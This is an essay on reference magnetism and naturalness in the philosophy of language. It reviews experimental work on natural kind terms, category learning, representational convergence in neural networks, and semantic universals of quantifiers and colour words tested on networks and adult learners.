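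Tobia and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that "water" has two senses, one for the underlying substance and one for the familiar appearance. Their mixed statement might also appeal to people who think the liquid is only loosely speaking water, or a borderline case. They suggest checking whether people would respond similarly when asked if a man of five feet eleven is tall. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 600 participants answered one of three sets of questions about similar discoveries. The results did not support the two-sense view and were consistent with underlying nature being the only criterion. An earlier study by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues had offered people the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 per cent chose it. Because responses depend so much on the options offered, none of these percentages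 reliably measures how many speakers use "water" in two senses.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, also defend two readings, one causal-historical and one descriptive, with the conversation determining which applies. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described. Devitt and Porter (2021) adapted the story in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*. In their version, early biologists described a scaly, bull-like animal with poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift, and historians have since found that the biologists were looking at wildebeests. If the description determines reference, catoblepas never existed, but if the causal history does, they are wildebeests and still live in Africa.

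Nichols and colleagues found that people's answers shifted with context and that some people contradicted themselves. Devitt and Porter suspected that the questions caused this, because asking whether a sentence is true supplies the wording for people. They had participants produce their own sentences about catoblepas and expected the results to favor the causal-historical theory, but they found evidence for both theories and more contradictions. They concluded that people are not competent with a word they have just met in a fantastical story, so experiments like these, including their own, are poor tests. They also gave up the assumption that one theory fits all kind terms. The histories of "jade" and "fish" are an independent reason to doubt that assumption.

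More familiar materials avoid part of this problem. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 90 Italians, half of them chemists, how much H₂O various liquids contain. For kinds of water, the average estimate was 69 per cent among laypeople and 96 per cent among chemists. For similar liquids that go by other names, the averages were 51 and 68 per cent, and the true figure was about 76. People therefore withhold the word "water" from many liquids that are mostly H₂O. Separate groups rated how typical each kind of water is. Laypeople's ratings closely followed its importance in human life (a correlation of 0.87) and had no significant relation to estimated H₂O. Chemists' ratings also followed importance (0.80), but could be predicted slightly better when H₂O was taken into account too.

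Mazzuca and colleagues also describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others. Indians and Indonesians were less likely than Americans to go by chemical structure in a Twin Earth case, but more likely to go by underlying nature in a story about lemons altered by an explosion. More educated participants relied more on underlying nature, especially for water. This fits Dupré's remark that children reliably have to be taught that whales are not fish. If schooling leads people to follow scientific categories, then the natural meaning becomes a better fit because people's use of the word has changed, not because naturalness overrides their use.

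These results count against the claim that speakers everywhere treat the most natural candidate as the referent. They do not refute magnetism, which is a theory of what words mean, not of what people say they mean. But a magnetist who sets speakers' answers aside can no longer appeal to the agreement about Twin Earth that made the case persuasive. If the answers instead count as part of the use of "water", that use may never have fit H₂O and the familiar-looking liquid equally well.

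### What a magnetist can say

Jade, fish and weed pose no special problem for the tie-breaker view, because in each case some meaning fits the word's use better than the nearby natural kind does. Anyone who gives naturalness more weight has to explain why these words don't refer to something more natural.

A magnetist could say that speakers never offered "weed" as a word for a natural kind. This is plainly right, and it can yield predictions if we first identify which words are kind terms. We could ask speakers whether they would let a specialist correct them about what a word applies to, even when the thing serves all their purposes. A later discovery should change what they apply the word to if they say yes, but not if they say no, as gardeners presumably would about "weed". But if the only evidence that "jade" is not a kind term is that dealers kept using it for both minerals, the magnetist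 is only redescribing what happened.

Even in its testable form, this reply departs from Lewis's view that naturalness constrains interpretation whether or not anyone intends it to. The reply makes naturalness matter because speakers intend to talk about natural kinds, and that intention is part of how they use the word. "Fish" complicates the reply further, because speakers did defer to science, as they understood it, and ended up with a category that biologists have little reason to recognise.

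Jadeite and nephrite are both definitely jade. A magnetist could say that the two minerals are about equally natural, so neither attracts the word more than the other. Mineralogists could establish this without looking at how anyone uses "jade", so the proposal allows a prediction in advance, but the prediction is wrong. If the two minerals tied for best candidate, it would be indeterminate which of them "jade" referred to, and a jadeite bracelet would not definitely be jade. The theory gets the right result only if the combined category is a better candidate than either mineral alone, which requires use to outweigh naturalness.

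A magnetist can still reply that naturalness counts toward what these words mean but is outweighed by use. This may well be true of "jade", since restricting the word to nephrite would make very many ordinary statements about jadeite false. But unless the magnetist specifies how much naturalness counts relative to fit with use, the same reply is available for any word that doesn't follow a natural kind, and whenever a word does follow one, the magnetist can say that naturalness outweighed use. The reply would become testable if someone used a few words to set limits on the weight of naturalness and then predicted what other words refer to. "Star" might set a lower limit, if people really were wrong about the sun, and "jade" an upper one. Setting either limit would require measuring how natural the candidate meanings are, which nobody can yet do for minerals, let alone for fish.

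## Whether what people find simple matches what is objectively natural

Nobody can yet measure how natural a category is by Lewis's standard, but psychologists can measure which categories people find easy to learn. An interpreter choosing among meanings that fit could therefore favour the one most salient to the speaker (the one the speaker most readily notices, learns and generalises with) instead of the one most natural in itself.

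The two policies often agree, but not always. Imagine a creature that cannot see and perceives its surroundings by echo and heat. It uses the word "zim" for lumps that return a sharp echo and feel cold, and every such lump it has met was iron. Its use of the word so far fits both "made of iron" and "sharp-echoing and cold". The first meaning is more natural because it is a matter of chemistry, while the second depends on the creature's senses. If the creature calls a cold, sharp-echoing block of glass a zim, it is wrong on the first policy and right on the second. A human interpreter also has to avoid a third meaning, "grey", which fits the creature's use but is salient only to humans.

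The creature's own reaction may settle the question. If it withdraws the word on learning that the block isn't iron, its use fits "iron" better than the other meaning, and the reverse is true if it refuses. The policies give different answers only if the creature has no settled reaction, or if naturalness can outweigh fit.

People are in the creature's position with colours. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same green to us. An alien physicist who insisted on objectively natural meanings might conclude that we are wrong to call all of them green. For colour words, at least, favouring what is salient to the speaker seems right.

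### Chalmers on where naturalness gets its influence

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of magnetism. In the strong kind, which he attributes to Lewis, naturalness helps determine what a word refers to, regardless of what its speakers think. In the weak kind, naturalness matters only because speakers take the word to stand for something natural. For instance, "electron" might mean "the relatively natural thing that plays such-and-such a role in physics".

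His evidence for the weak kind is that naturalness matters more for some words than for others. "Mass" seems to require a natural referent. "Weight" requires one less, since otherwise it would presumably refer to mass, and "Canberra" less still. These differences match how far speakers themselves expect the referent to be natural. Chalmers then presents the strong view with a dilemma:

1. Either naturalness can overrule the judgements that speakers would make after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them, or it cannot.
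2. If it can, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders.
3. If it cannot, speakers' own judgements already reflect whatever influence naturalness has, and there is no reason to add a further influence.

The second step is a good objection to giving naturalness much weight against fit. The third is weaker, as Chalmers partly concedes, because speakers' judgements leave ties. Even then, he suggests, naturalness might need to fix the referent of only one word, "natural", and descriptions such as "the natural thing that does so-and-so" could then fix the referents of other words. He finds this view pleasing but odd, and would rather start from conscious experience and the role of concepts in inference.

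Chalmers still gives naturalness a limited role. Someone whose reasoning malfunctions might be disposed to answer 5 when adding 65 and 78, yet still mean addition by "plus". Chalmers suggests that she means addition either because that is how she ought to reason or because addition is so natural. This compromise gives priority to the speaker's dispositions where they are settled and rational, and leaves objective naturalness for the remaining cases.

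### Learning to sort amoebas

Experiments on category learning show what people find simple. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* reports an experiment in which participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas varied in up to four features of their nuclei (size, shape, shading and number), each with two possible values. Participants first saw every possible amoeba on one screen, with members of the species in the upper half and non-members in the lower half. The 
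screen stayed up for five seconds per member, or per non-member if there were fewer of those. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and classified each as a member or not. The experiment had 215 participants, and the species covered 41 logically different types of rule.

Feldman measured a rule's complexity by counting how many times features appear in the shortest formula that expresses it using only "and", "or" and "not". People made more errors on rules with higher counts. They did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

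The label has an effect even though a category and its complement have formulas of the same length. Dorr and Hawthorne used this equality to argue against measuring naturalness by length, since electrons resemble one another and non-electrons do not. People's preference for the smaller group suggests that something besides length makes a category easy for them, and resemblance among its members is a plausible candidate.

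Feldman started from a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. Three binary features give eight possible objects, and the rules that pick out four of them fall into six types. People found the first type easiest, the second harder, the third to fifth harder still and about equally hard, and the sixth hardest. Feldman reported that the formula lengths predict this order exactly, but he found the formulas by approximate methods, and two of them can be shortened.

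| Type | Example of a rule | Length in Feldman | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | small | 1 | 1 |
| II | large and round, or small and pointed | 4 | 4 |
| III | dark and pointed, or light and small | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one of large, round and dark | 6 | 5 |
| V | large if round and dark, otherwise small | 6 | 6 |
| VI | none or exactly two of large, round and dark | 10 | 10 |

For type III, Feldman's formula is equivalent to "small and not both round and dark, or large, pointed and dark", which mentions six features. The rule in the table picks out the same four objects but mentions only four features. Types II and III therefore tie in length, although people find II easier, and the three types that people find equally hard have formulas of different lengths. The easiest type still has the shortest formula and the hardest the longest, so the trend remains, but the match between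 length and difficulty is no longer exact.

Carcassi and Szymanik showed that the lengths also depend on the choice of logical words. If "exactly one of" counted as a single basic operation, type VI would need only three mentions of features and would be simpler than type III. People find type VI the hardest of all, so they apparently don't treat "exactly one of" as basic.

*The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary on the experiment, suggested that this kind of complexity measures the "naturalness" of a concept. But it does so only relative to a choice of features. Call a nucleus "matched" if it is large and round or small and pointed. For someone who starts from size and matching, type II (being matched) has length 1, and being round has length 4, because a nucleus is round if it is large and matched or small and unmatched. Green and grue are symmetric in the same way. Participants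 found "round" easier than "matched", which shows that they start from shape, not matching. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this tradition as measuring complexity over simple *perceptual* features. A creature that perceived matching directly might find type II as easy as people find type I.

Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories defined on two dimensions, including very irregular ones. This extends the result to other categories, but the dimensions are again ones that people perceive. Both experiments support a preference for short rules built from salient features, but they don't test whether people prefer properties that are natural by the standards of physics.

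### What children take a new word to mean

A child who hears a new word has the interpreter's problem, since countless meanings fit the few times she has heard it. Psychologists have found that learners strongly prefer some of these meanings to others. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. Both groups tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material was different. Ellen Markman and others found that children usually take a new noun to apply to a whole object and not to one of its parts. A learner with that preference will take a word for rabbits to mean rabbits, not undetached parts of rabbits, even though Lewis was unsure that rabbits are much more natural.

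Children's preference for shape fits salience better than objective naturalness. Objects of the same shape can have almost nothing else in common physically, while samples of one material are chemically alike. But shape is a good guide to an artefact's function, so a child who relies on it will usually guess correctly what adults mean.

In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how the number of examples affects such guesses. After seeing one Dalmatian with a new label, people were fairly willing to extend the label to other dogs, but after seeing three, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. The three examples are also consistent with the word meaning "dog", but then it would be a strange coincidence that every example was a Dalmatian.

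Suppose there are 50 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians, and a teacher picks examples of a word at random from the things it applies to. Picking a Dalmatian is then ten times as likely if the word means "Dalmatian" as if it means "dog". Picking three in a row is 10³, or 1,000, times as likely. This explains how learners can revise their first guess without anyone correcting them.

But the same calculation favours still narrower meanings. If the word applied only to the three dogs already shown, the examples would be (5/3)³, or about 4.6, times as likely as if it meant Dalmatian. The learner needs some prior reason not to consider that meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum took their model's candidate meanings from people's ratings of how similar the objects were. So the model shows that human similarity judgements are a good source of candidate meanings, but it does not explain why some categories are candidates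 and others are not.

### Concepts as regions of a similarity space

Peter Gärdenfors and Igor Douven base their account of natural concepts on judgements of similarity. Psychologists can represent these judgements as a space in which similar things lie close together. For colours, the dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation. For Gärdenfors, a natural concept is a convex region of such a space, which means that if two points are in the region, so is everything between them. For example, if two shades are green, any shade between them is also green.

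Many useless regions are convex too, so Douven and Gärdenfors add requirements of good design. A system of concepts should be easy to learn and remember. It should also divide the space so that each concept has a typical example that resembles its other members and is easy to distinguish from those of other concepts. Once the space and the limits on memory are fixed, which system is best is an objective matter.

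Grue fails the test in a colour space with an added dimension for the time of first examination. A green thing examined early and a blue thing examined late are both grue, but a turquoise thing halfway between them need not be. But someone could draw a different space in which grue things lie together and green things do not. The proposal excludes grue because people's judgements of similarity yield the first space. For the creature that perceives echoes and heat, "sharp-echoing and cold" could be a convex, well-designed region, while "grey" would have no place in its space. So this account favours what is salient to the speaker, though it uses an objective standard for dividing up the speaker's own space.

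Salience can explain only so much. The claim that a person finds green things similar describes her mind, and "finds green things similar until t, and grue things thereafter" fits everything she has done so far just as well. Nobody takes this second description seriously, but she may never have thought about her own judgements of similarity, so her finding it strange can't be what excludes it. The interpreter needs a preference for simple or natural theories of minds, even if not for natural referents. Weatherson and Chalmers accept something close to this.

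### Would other minds find the same things salient?

If all capable minds found the same properties salient, the two policies would rarely give different answers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has defended a view like this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. His standard example is a gas. Its molecules collide so chaotically that information about their starting positions soon becomes useless for prediction. Only a few quantities remain useful, such as the energy, the volume and the number of particles. Humans, aliens and machines that want to predict the gas's behavior should therefore all end up using them.

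Wentworth makes this precise by looking for summaries that meet two conditions. An observer who knows the summary should learn almost nothing more about the other parts of the system from any one part. She should also be able to work out the summary from any single part. He has proved that such summaries, where they exist, carry over between minds that model the same data differently. The hypothesis adds that many such summaries exist in the world and that they roughly match human concepts.

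The theorem doesn't establish that added claim, and even in the gas example, the observer has some choice. Someone whose instruments distinguish two isotopes needs one more number, for their proportions. Wentworth's standard also differs from Lewis's in ranking summaries by how much they help with prediction rather than by the length of their definitions in physics, so it is closer to Weatherson's inductive naturalness.

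Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A network represents each picture or sentence by a list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as close together. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they measured what share of the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model were also among the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

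Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with an argument about an idealised world that consists of separate events:

1. Some learners represent two events a and b as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance, which is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].
2. If every event produces a different image and a different sentence, the images and the sentences have the same probabilities as the events.
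3. So a learner that sees only images and one that reads only sentences arrive at the same similarities.

The second premise is the problematic one for creatures with other senses. The creature that perceives echoes and heat cannot distinguish two vases that differ only in colour. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation.

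### How much the models really agree

Later work has reduced the estimate of how much the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways to get a high score by chance. On some measures, networks that use longer lists of numbers score higher even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions to estimate the score expected by chance, then corrected for it. The correlation between agreement with vision models and skill at language fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours.

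Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include anything with wheels. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. In the larger set, a vision model might put a car next to others in the same pose, while a language model might put it next to others of the same make. The overlap was stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The models therefore agree on broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the members within them differently. Koepke and colleagues compare them to ticks and bats, which live in the same world but perceive different parts of it.

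The strongest recent support comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the change to a language model's internal state that most increases its chance of producing that word. They did the same for each category in 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Using nearly 600 category names, they fitted a single rotation from one set of changes to the other, then tested it on 120 new categories. Applying a language model's rotated change to a classifier multiplied the odds of the matching category by about 20 on average, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models.

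This shows that some common structure affects what the models do. But the rotated change had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own change, and about two-thirds of that effect also extended to closely related categories, so the agreement is again mostly coarse.

### Shared data or a shared world

The networks may agree because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and designed the networks, which is a simpler explanation than that the networks have found the objective structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored higher for similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that chance can inflate this measure, among others, so the comparison may partly reflect that inflation. Either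 way, a high raw score is poor evidence that models have learned the same thing about the world.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a good deal of structure, but distinguish this from the claims that the structure is accurate and that it is fundamental. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as words for serpents and monsters, and so do pictures of dragons, though dragons don't exist. A word that is central to the shared structure might also have a long, grue-like definition in fundamental terms. They explain the shared structure by the fact that things people experience together appear together in their sentences and pictures. Ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths that human eyes can see, so an image model in effect learns from what human senses detect.

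The image classifiers in Murphy and Brostow's experiment fit this explanation well. They had no text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and labelled the training pictures. Image models that learned without labels agreed with language models on this structure less than networks with randomised layers did. This suggests the classifiers' agreement with language models depends on categories that people supplied.

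But shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because human experience has causes too. Mountains and trails occur together in photographs and in sentences because trails run up mountains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. That structure includes the world and the people who selected what to record, and the existing comparisons don't separate the two.

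Simulated worlds could help, and Ramidi and Scharp suggest building ones whose underlying factors are known and giving independent learners different kinds of data about them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that learn to predict the same environment, with limits that depend on their architecture. For a theory of meaning, the informative test would use learners that share an environment but have different senses. If they formed different categories, an interpreter would have to know what was salient to each of them. If they formed the same categories, favoring salient meanings and favoring objectively natural ones would lead to the same interpretations, so the learners' use of words would not show which policy was correct.

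## Shared features of word meanings across languages, and how easily networks learn them

Both laboratory experiments and the vocabularies of the world's languages provide evidence about which meanings learners favour. If no known language has a single word for a certain kind of meaning, an interpreter has some reason to doubt that an unfamiliar word has a meaning of that kind.

A semantic universal is a property shared by the meanings of all, or nearly all, words of some kind across languages. Linguists have studied such properties most closely in determiners, words such as "some", "all" and "most" that combine with a noun. The meaning of a determiner is a quantifier, a rule that takes two sets and gives true or false. In "some dots are red", the sets are the dots and the red things, and the rule gives true if at least one thing belongs to both.

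### Monotonicity

"Some students smoke cigars" implies "some students smoke", because everyone who smokes cigars smokes. "Some" is upward monotone, meaning that a true sentence of this form stays true when the set the predicate describes, here the people who smoke cigars, is enlarged. "At most 3" is downward monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when that set shrinks. For example, if at most 3 students smoke, then at most 3 smoke cigars. "An even number of" is neither, since each additional red dot switches "an even number of the dots are red" between true and false.

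The table takes eight dots and gives the truth value of each sentence for every possible number of red ones.

| … of the dots are red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | F | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| at most 3 | T | T | T | T | F | F | F | F | F |
| between 3 and 5 | F | F | F | T | T | T | F | F | F |
| at least 6 or at most 2 | T | T | T | F | F | F | T | T | T |
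| an even number | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T |

In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple determiner, in any language, is either monotone or a conjunction of monotone quantifiers. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, explain that the second option allows for numerals that mean "exactly three", since this is "at least three and at most three". It also allows for the Polish word *kilka*, which dictionaries usually gloss as "between three and nine". The proposal excludes the last two rows of the table. It implies that no language has a simple determiner meaning "an even number of", though speakers can still express this meaning with a phrase, as they do in English.

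### Learning speed in neural networks

In *Learnability and semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) propose that meanings that satisfy such universals are individually easier to learn, and that languages tend to have words for easily learned meanings. They object to an older explanation, that the universals help children by leaving fewer meanings to consider. Any restriction would do that, they argue, so it cannot explain why languages have these universals and not others.

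They tested the first part of this proposal on recurrent neural networks, which process their input one item at a time and keep a running memory of it. Each input described up to 20 objects. For every object, the network received a code for whether it belonged to the first set, the second, both or neither, along with an arbitrary label for the determiner. The network then output whether the sentence was true, and training adjusted its connections to reduce its errors.

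Each network learned two quantifiers at once, a minimal pair in which only one had the universal property. The first pair was "at least 4", which is monotone, and "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not. A quantifier counted as learned once the network's accuracy on new examples rose above 95 per cent and stayed there. In 30 runs from different random starting points, the networks learned "at least 4" significantly earlier. They also learned "at most 3" earlier than "at least 6 or at most 2".

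Another pair tested the universal that a determiner depends only on how many things are in each set, not on which things they are or their order. The networks learned "at least 3" faster than "the first 3". Recurrent networks can lose track of the beginning of a long sequence, so Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also tried "the last 3", and the networks again learned "at least 3" faster.

Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, point out a limit of the first pair. "At least 6 or at most 2" is the exact negation of "between 3 and 5", as the table shows. A network can turn one into the other by swapping its two outputs, so the two should be equally easy to learn. But Barwise and Cooper's universal allows "between 3 and 5" and excludes "at least 6 or at most 2". "Not all" raises a similar problem. It is the negation of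 "all" and has every property these experiments test, but apparently no language has a single word for it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that ease of learning only determines which meanings are good candidates for a word, and that languages differ in which candidates they use.

Another possible explanation is that "at least 6 or at most 2" is harder to learn simply because its definition contains an "or". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply, as Goodman did about grue, that whether a definition contains an "or" depends on which terms we take as basic. We can define "exactly n" as "at least n and at most n", but we can equally define "at least n" as "exactly n or more than n". They suggest measuring complexity by how easily a network learns a meaning, at least until someone finds a better measure.

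### Degrees of monotonicity

Because a few hand-picked pairs may not be representative, Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld in 2025 sampled a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar that generates mathematical definitions. They measured how much error a network made on each quantifier in a fixed amount of training and compared this with the quantifier's degree of monotonicity.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik define the degree as follows. Let Q* be the narrowest upward monotone quantifier that is true whenever Q is. If Q is "between 3 and 5", Q* is "at least 3". Then

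degree of Q = [H(Q) − H(Q given Q*)] / H(Q),

where H(Q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether Q is true, and H(Q given Q*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether Q* is true. Suppose there are eight dots and all 256 ways of colouring them red or blue are equally likely. "Between 3 and 5" is true of 182 of these, so H(Q) is about 0.87 bits. Learning whether at least 3 dots are red reduces this to 0.56 on average, and the degree is 0.35.

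A meaning's degree is not fixed, because it depends on the number of dots. With only five, "between 3 and 5" is true in the same cases as "at least 3", so its degree is 1. Published values for situations of a single fixed size are 1 for "some", 0.75 for "between 3 and 5" and 0.001 for "an even number of". This ranking matches intuition.

Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld found that more monotone quantifiers were easier to learn. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report the same pattern for recurrent networks and for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

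*Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2021) simulates how what individual learners find easy can shape a whole language. The simulations ran for 300 generations of ten small networks each. The first generation started with random quantifiers, which are almost never monotone. Each later network learned from a limited sample of judgements by one network in the previous generation, so it made mistakes that the next generation learned from. Under many settings, the quantifiers became almost fully monotone. The networks never used their words to communicate, so a bias in learning was enough to produce monotonicity.

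### Colour words

Gärdenfors's requirement that natural concepts be convex provides a similar universal for colour words, which a large survey of colour naming supports. To test whether convexity makes colour words easier to learn, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik divided a colour space into seven categories in many artificial ways. They measured each category's convexity as the share of the smallest convex region containing it that the category filled. Networks classified new shades more accurately when the categories were more convex, even after controlling for other geometrical properties.

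This experiment cannot show that convex categories are objectively natural, because the network received each shade as a point in a space that scientists designed so that distances match human judgements of similarity. It shows that categories suited to human vision are easy to learn for a network whose input already reflects those judgements.

For some other words, linguists build the space of meanings from the words themselves. In the standard map of indefinite pronouns, such as "someone" and "anyone", two uses are neighbours if some language has a single word for both. The universal is that every such pronoun covers a connected region of this map. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that the map and the universal are not independent, and that the universal can be tested only on languages that were not used to draw the map.

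### Adults learning "gleeb"

Ramotowska and colleagues tested the same ideas on 372 adult English speakers. Each tried to learn one meaning for the invented word "gleeb" by judging sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red" about a row of up to eight shapes. They received feedback on 84 trials and then answered 12 more without it. In the table, a participant counts as having learned the word if they got at least 10 of the last 12 answers right.

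| Meaning of "gleeb" | Property it lacks | Average accuracy | Learned the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | none | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | none | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | monotonicity | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | monotonicity, convexity | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | dependence on number alone | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | dependence on number alone | 70% | 23% |
| not all | none | 67% | 43% |
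| not only | conservativity | 53% | 4% |

People found "at least 3" clearly easier to learn than the quantifiers it was compared with. But "at most 2" is also monotone, and people did not learn it significantly better than "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". Ramotowska and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to rows with no shapes of the right colour. People learning "at most 2" or "an even number" did no better than chance on those rows. So monotonicity is only one of the things that make a quantifier easy for people to learn.

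Adults also already speak a language whose determiners have these properties. When asked what "gleeb" meant, many participants wrote "most", "some" or another familiar word. Ramotowska and colleagues compared people who named the right meaning, people who named a wrong determiner and people who named none. The advantage of "at least 3" over "an even number" remained, but the difference between "at least 3" and "the first 3" was no longer significant. Even the first result has another possible explanation, because someone who wrongly settles on "most" will still often be right when the true meaning is "at least 3". The researchers chose test items on which no common English determiner would get a perfect score, but a wrong guess could still earn more partial credit for some meanings than for others. Networks that start with no language don't have this problem, so the two kinds of experiment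 support each other where they agree.

### Conservativity

"Every student passed" is equivalent to "every student is a student who passed". To check either, we only need to look at students. Quantifiers with this property are called conservative, and linguists have proposed that all determiners are conservative. "Not only students passed" lacks the property, because its truth depends on people who are not students.

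"Only" looks like a counterexample, and the usual reply is that it is an adverb, not a determiner. That may be right, since "only" also combines with verbs and names. But if linguists didn't count a word as a determiner just because it lacked the property, the universal would be true by definition.

Conservativity is also the only one of the three universals that the 2019 network results did not support. The networks learned "not all" as fast as "not only", and "most" as fast as an invented non-conservative quantifier. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expected this. "Not all" is true if some object belongs only to the first set, and "not only" is true if some object belongs only to the second. The network's input marked these two kinds of object with just two different labels, so learning either quantifier was the same task.

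Results with people are mixed. Spenader and de Villiers recount that Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz taught children "gleeb" with one of these two meanings, and the children did better with "not all". That experiment had only ten children for each meaning, and Spenader and de Villiers failed to replicate the result with groups of nine. The adults in the table found "not only" by far the hardest meaning, and only two of 46 learned it. But an earlier, similar experiment by Ramotowska, without the words "of the", found no difference. English speakers do not say "not only of the squares", so the sentence's grammar may have kept participants from considering that meaning.

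This fits the view that conservativity has nothing to do with which meanings get words. Some linguists argue that the way grammar combines a determiner with the rest of a sentence makes every determiner behave conservatively, whatever it means on its own. If they are right, the universal is not evidence about which meanings learners favour.

### Short, easy or useful

Ease of learning has two main rivals as an explanation, one of which is description length. In 2023 Iris van de Pol and colleagues generated tens of thousands of quantifiers in a hypothetical language of thought, with symbols for sets, numbers and logical operations. Quantifiers with each of the three properties had shorter definitions on average. But "not all" and "not only" were equally complex, although the adults above found one much harder than the other. Van de Pol and colleagues also tried a measure based on how far a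 computer can compress a quantifier's pattern of truth values, which approximates Kolmogorov complexity. On that measure monotone quantifiers were still simpler, but quantifiers with the other two properties were often more complex.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik compared the two explanations in a regression on Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld's data. Ease of learning predicted a quantifier's degree of monotonicity much better than description length did. Adding ease of learning to a model with description length explained significantly more of the variation, but adding description length to a model with ease of learning explained very little more. This is good evidence that the two measures can differ in what they predict. However, the regression covers only monotonicity, which is a property of meanings, and doesn't predict whether any language has a word for them. Description length might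 also predict monotonicity better if it were calculated with other basic symbols.

The other rival, efficient communication, holds that a vocabulary balances complexity against communicative cost. Researchers usually measure complexity by adding up the lengths of the shortest definitions of all the vocabulary's words. Williams measured the eligibility of an interpretation in the same way, but with definitions in the language of physics instead of a language of thought. Communicative cost rises as listeners recover what the speaker had in mind less often. Suppose there are four equally likely things to say. With one word for all of them, a listener who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so the communicative cost is 0.75. With two words that cover two things each, it is 0.5, and with four words it is 0. A vocabulary is efficient if no possible vocabulary has both lower complexity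 and lower communicative cost.

In a 2021 study by Steinert-Threlkeld, artificial sets of quantifiers were more monotone the closer they came to efficiency. A later study of words such as "may" and "must" compared artificial languages with 27 real ones. "May" can express what is possible given the evidence or what the rules permit. No known language has a word with just two meanings, what is possible given the evidence and what the rules require. None of the efficient languages in the study had such a word either, and the real languages came closer to efficiency than the artificial ones. Efficiency also distinguished real colour vocabularies from artificial variants better than convexity did, and considering convexity as well helped little.

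Efficiency depends on what people need to talk about, which the other two explanations leave out. This would help explain words such as "weed". Defining "weed" in botanical terms takes many words, but gardeners mention weeds often enough to make a separate word worthwhile.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call nearly all of these results "how-possibly" explanations. Each shows that some pressure is enough to favour a universal, but not that languages would lack the universal without it. Since simple meanings also tend to be easy to learn and efficient vocabularies tend to be simple, the evidence so far doesn't distinguish the effects of simplicity, ease of learning and efficiency. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose experiments that remove one pressure at a time.

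### Would every learner agree?

In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik go further and propose an "ease-of-learning invariance thesis", which says that all sufficiently general learners share one ordering of meanings from easy to hard, and that semantic universals follow this ordering. Learners may differ by something like the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity. If the thesis is true, ease of learning is a property of meanings themselves and not just of particular learners, which would bring it much closer to Lewis's naturalness.

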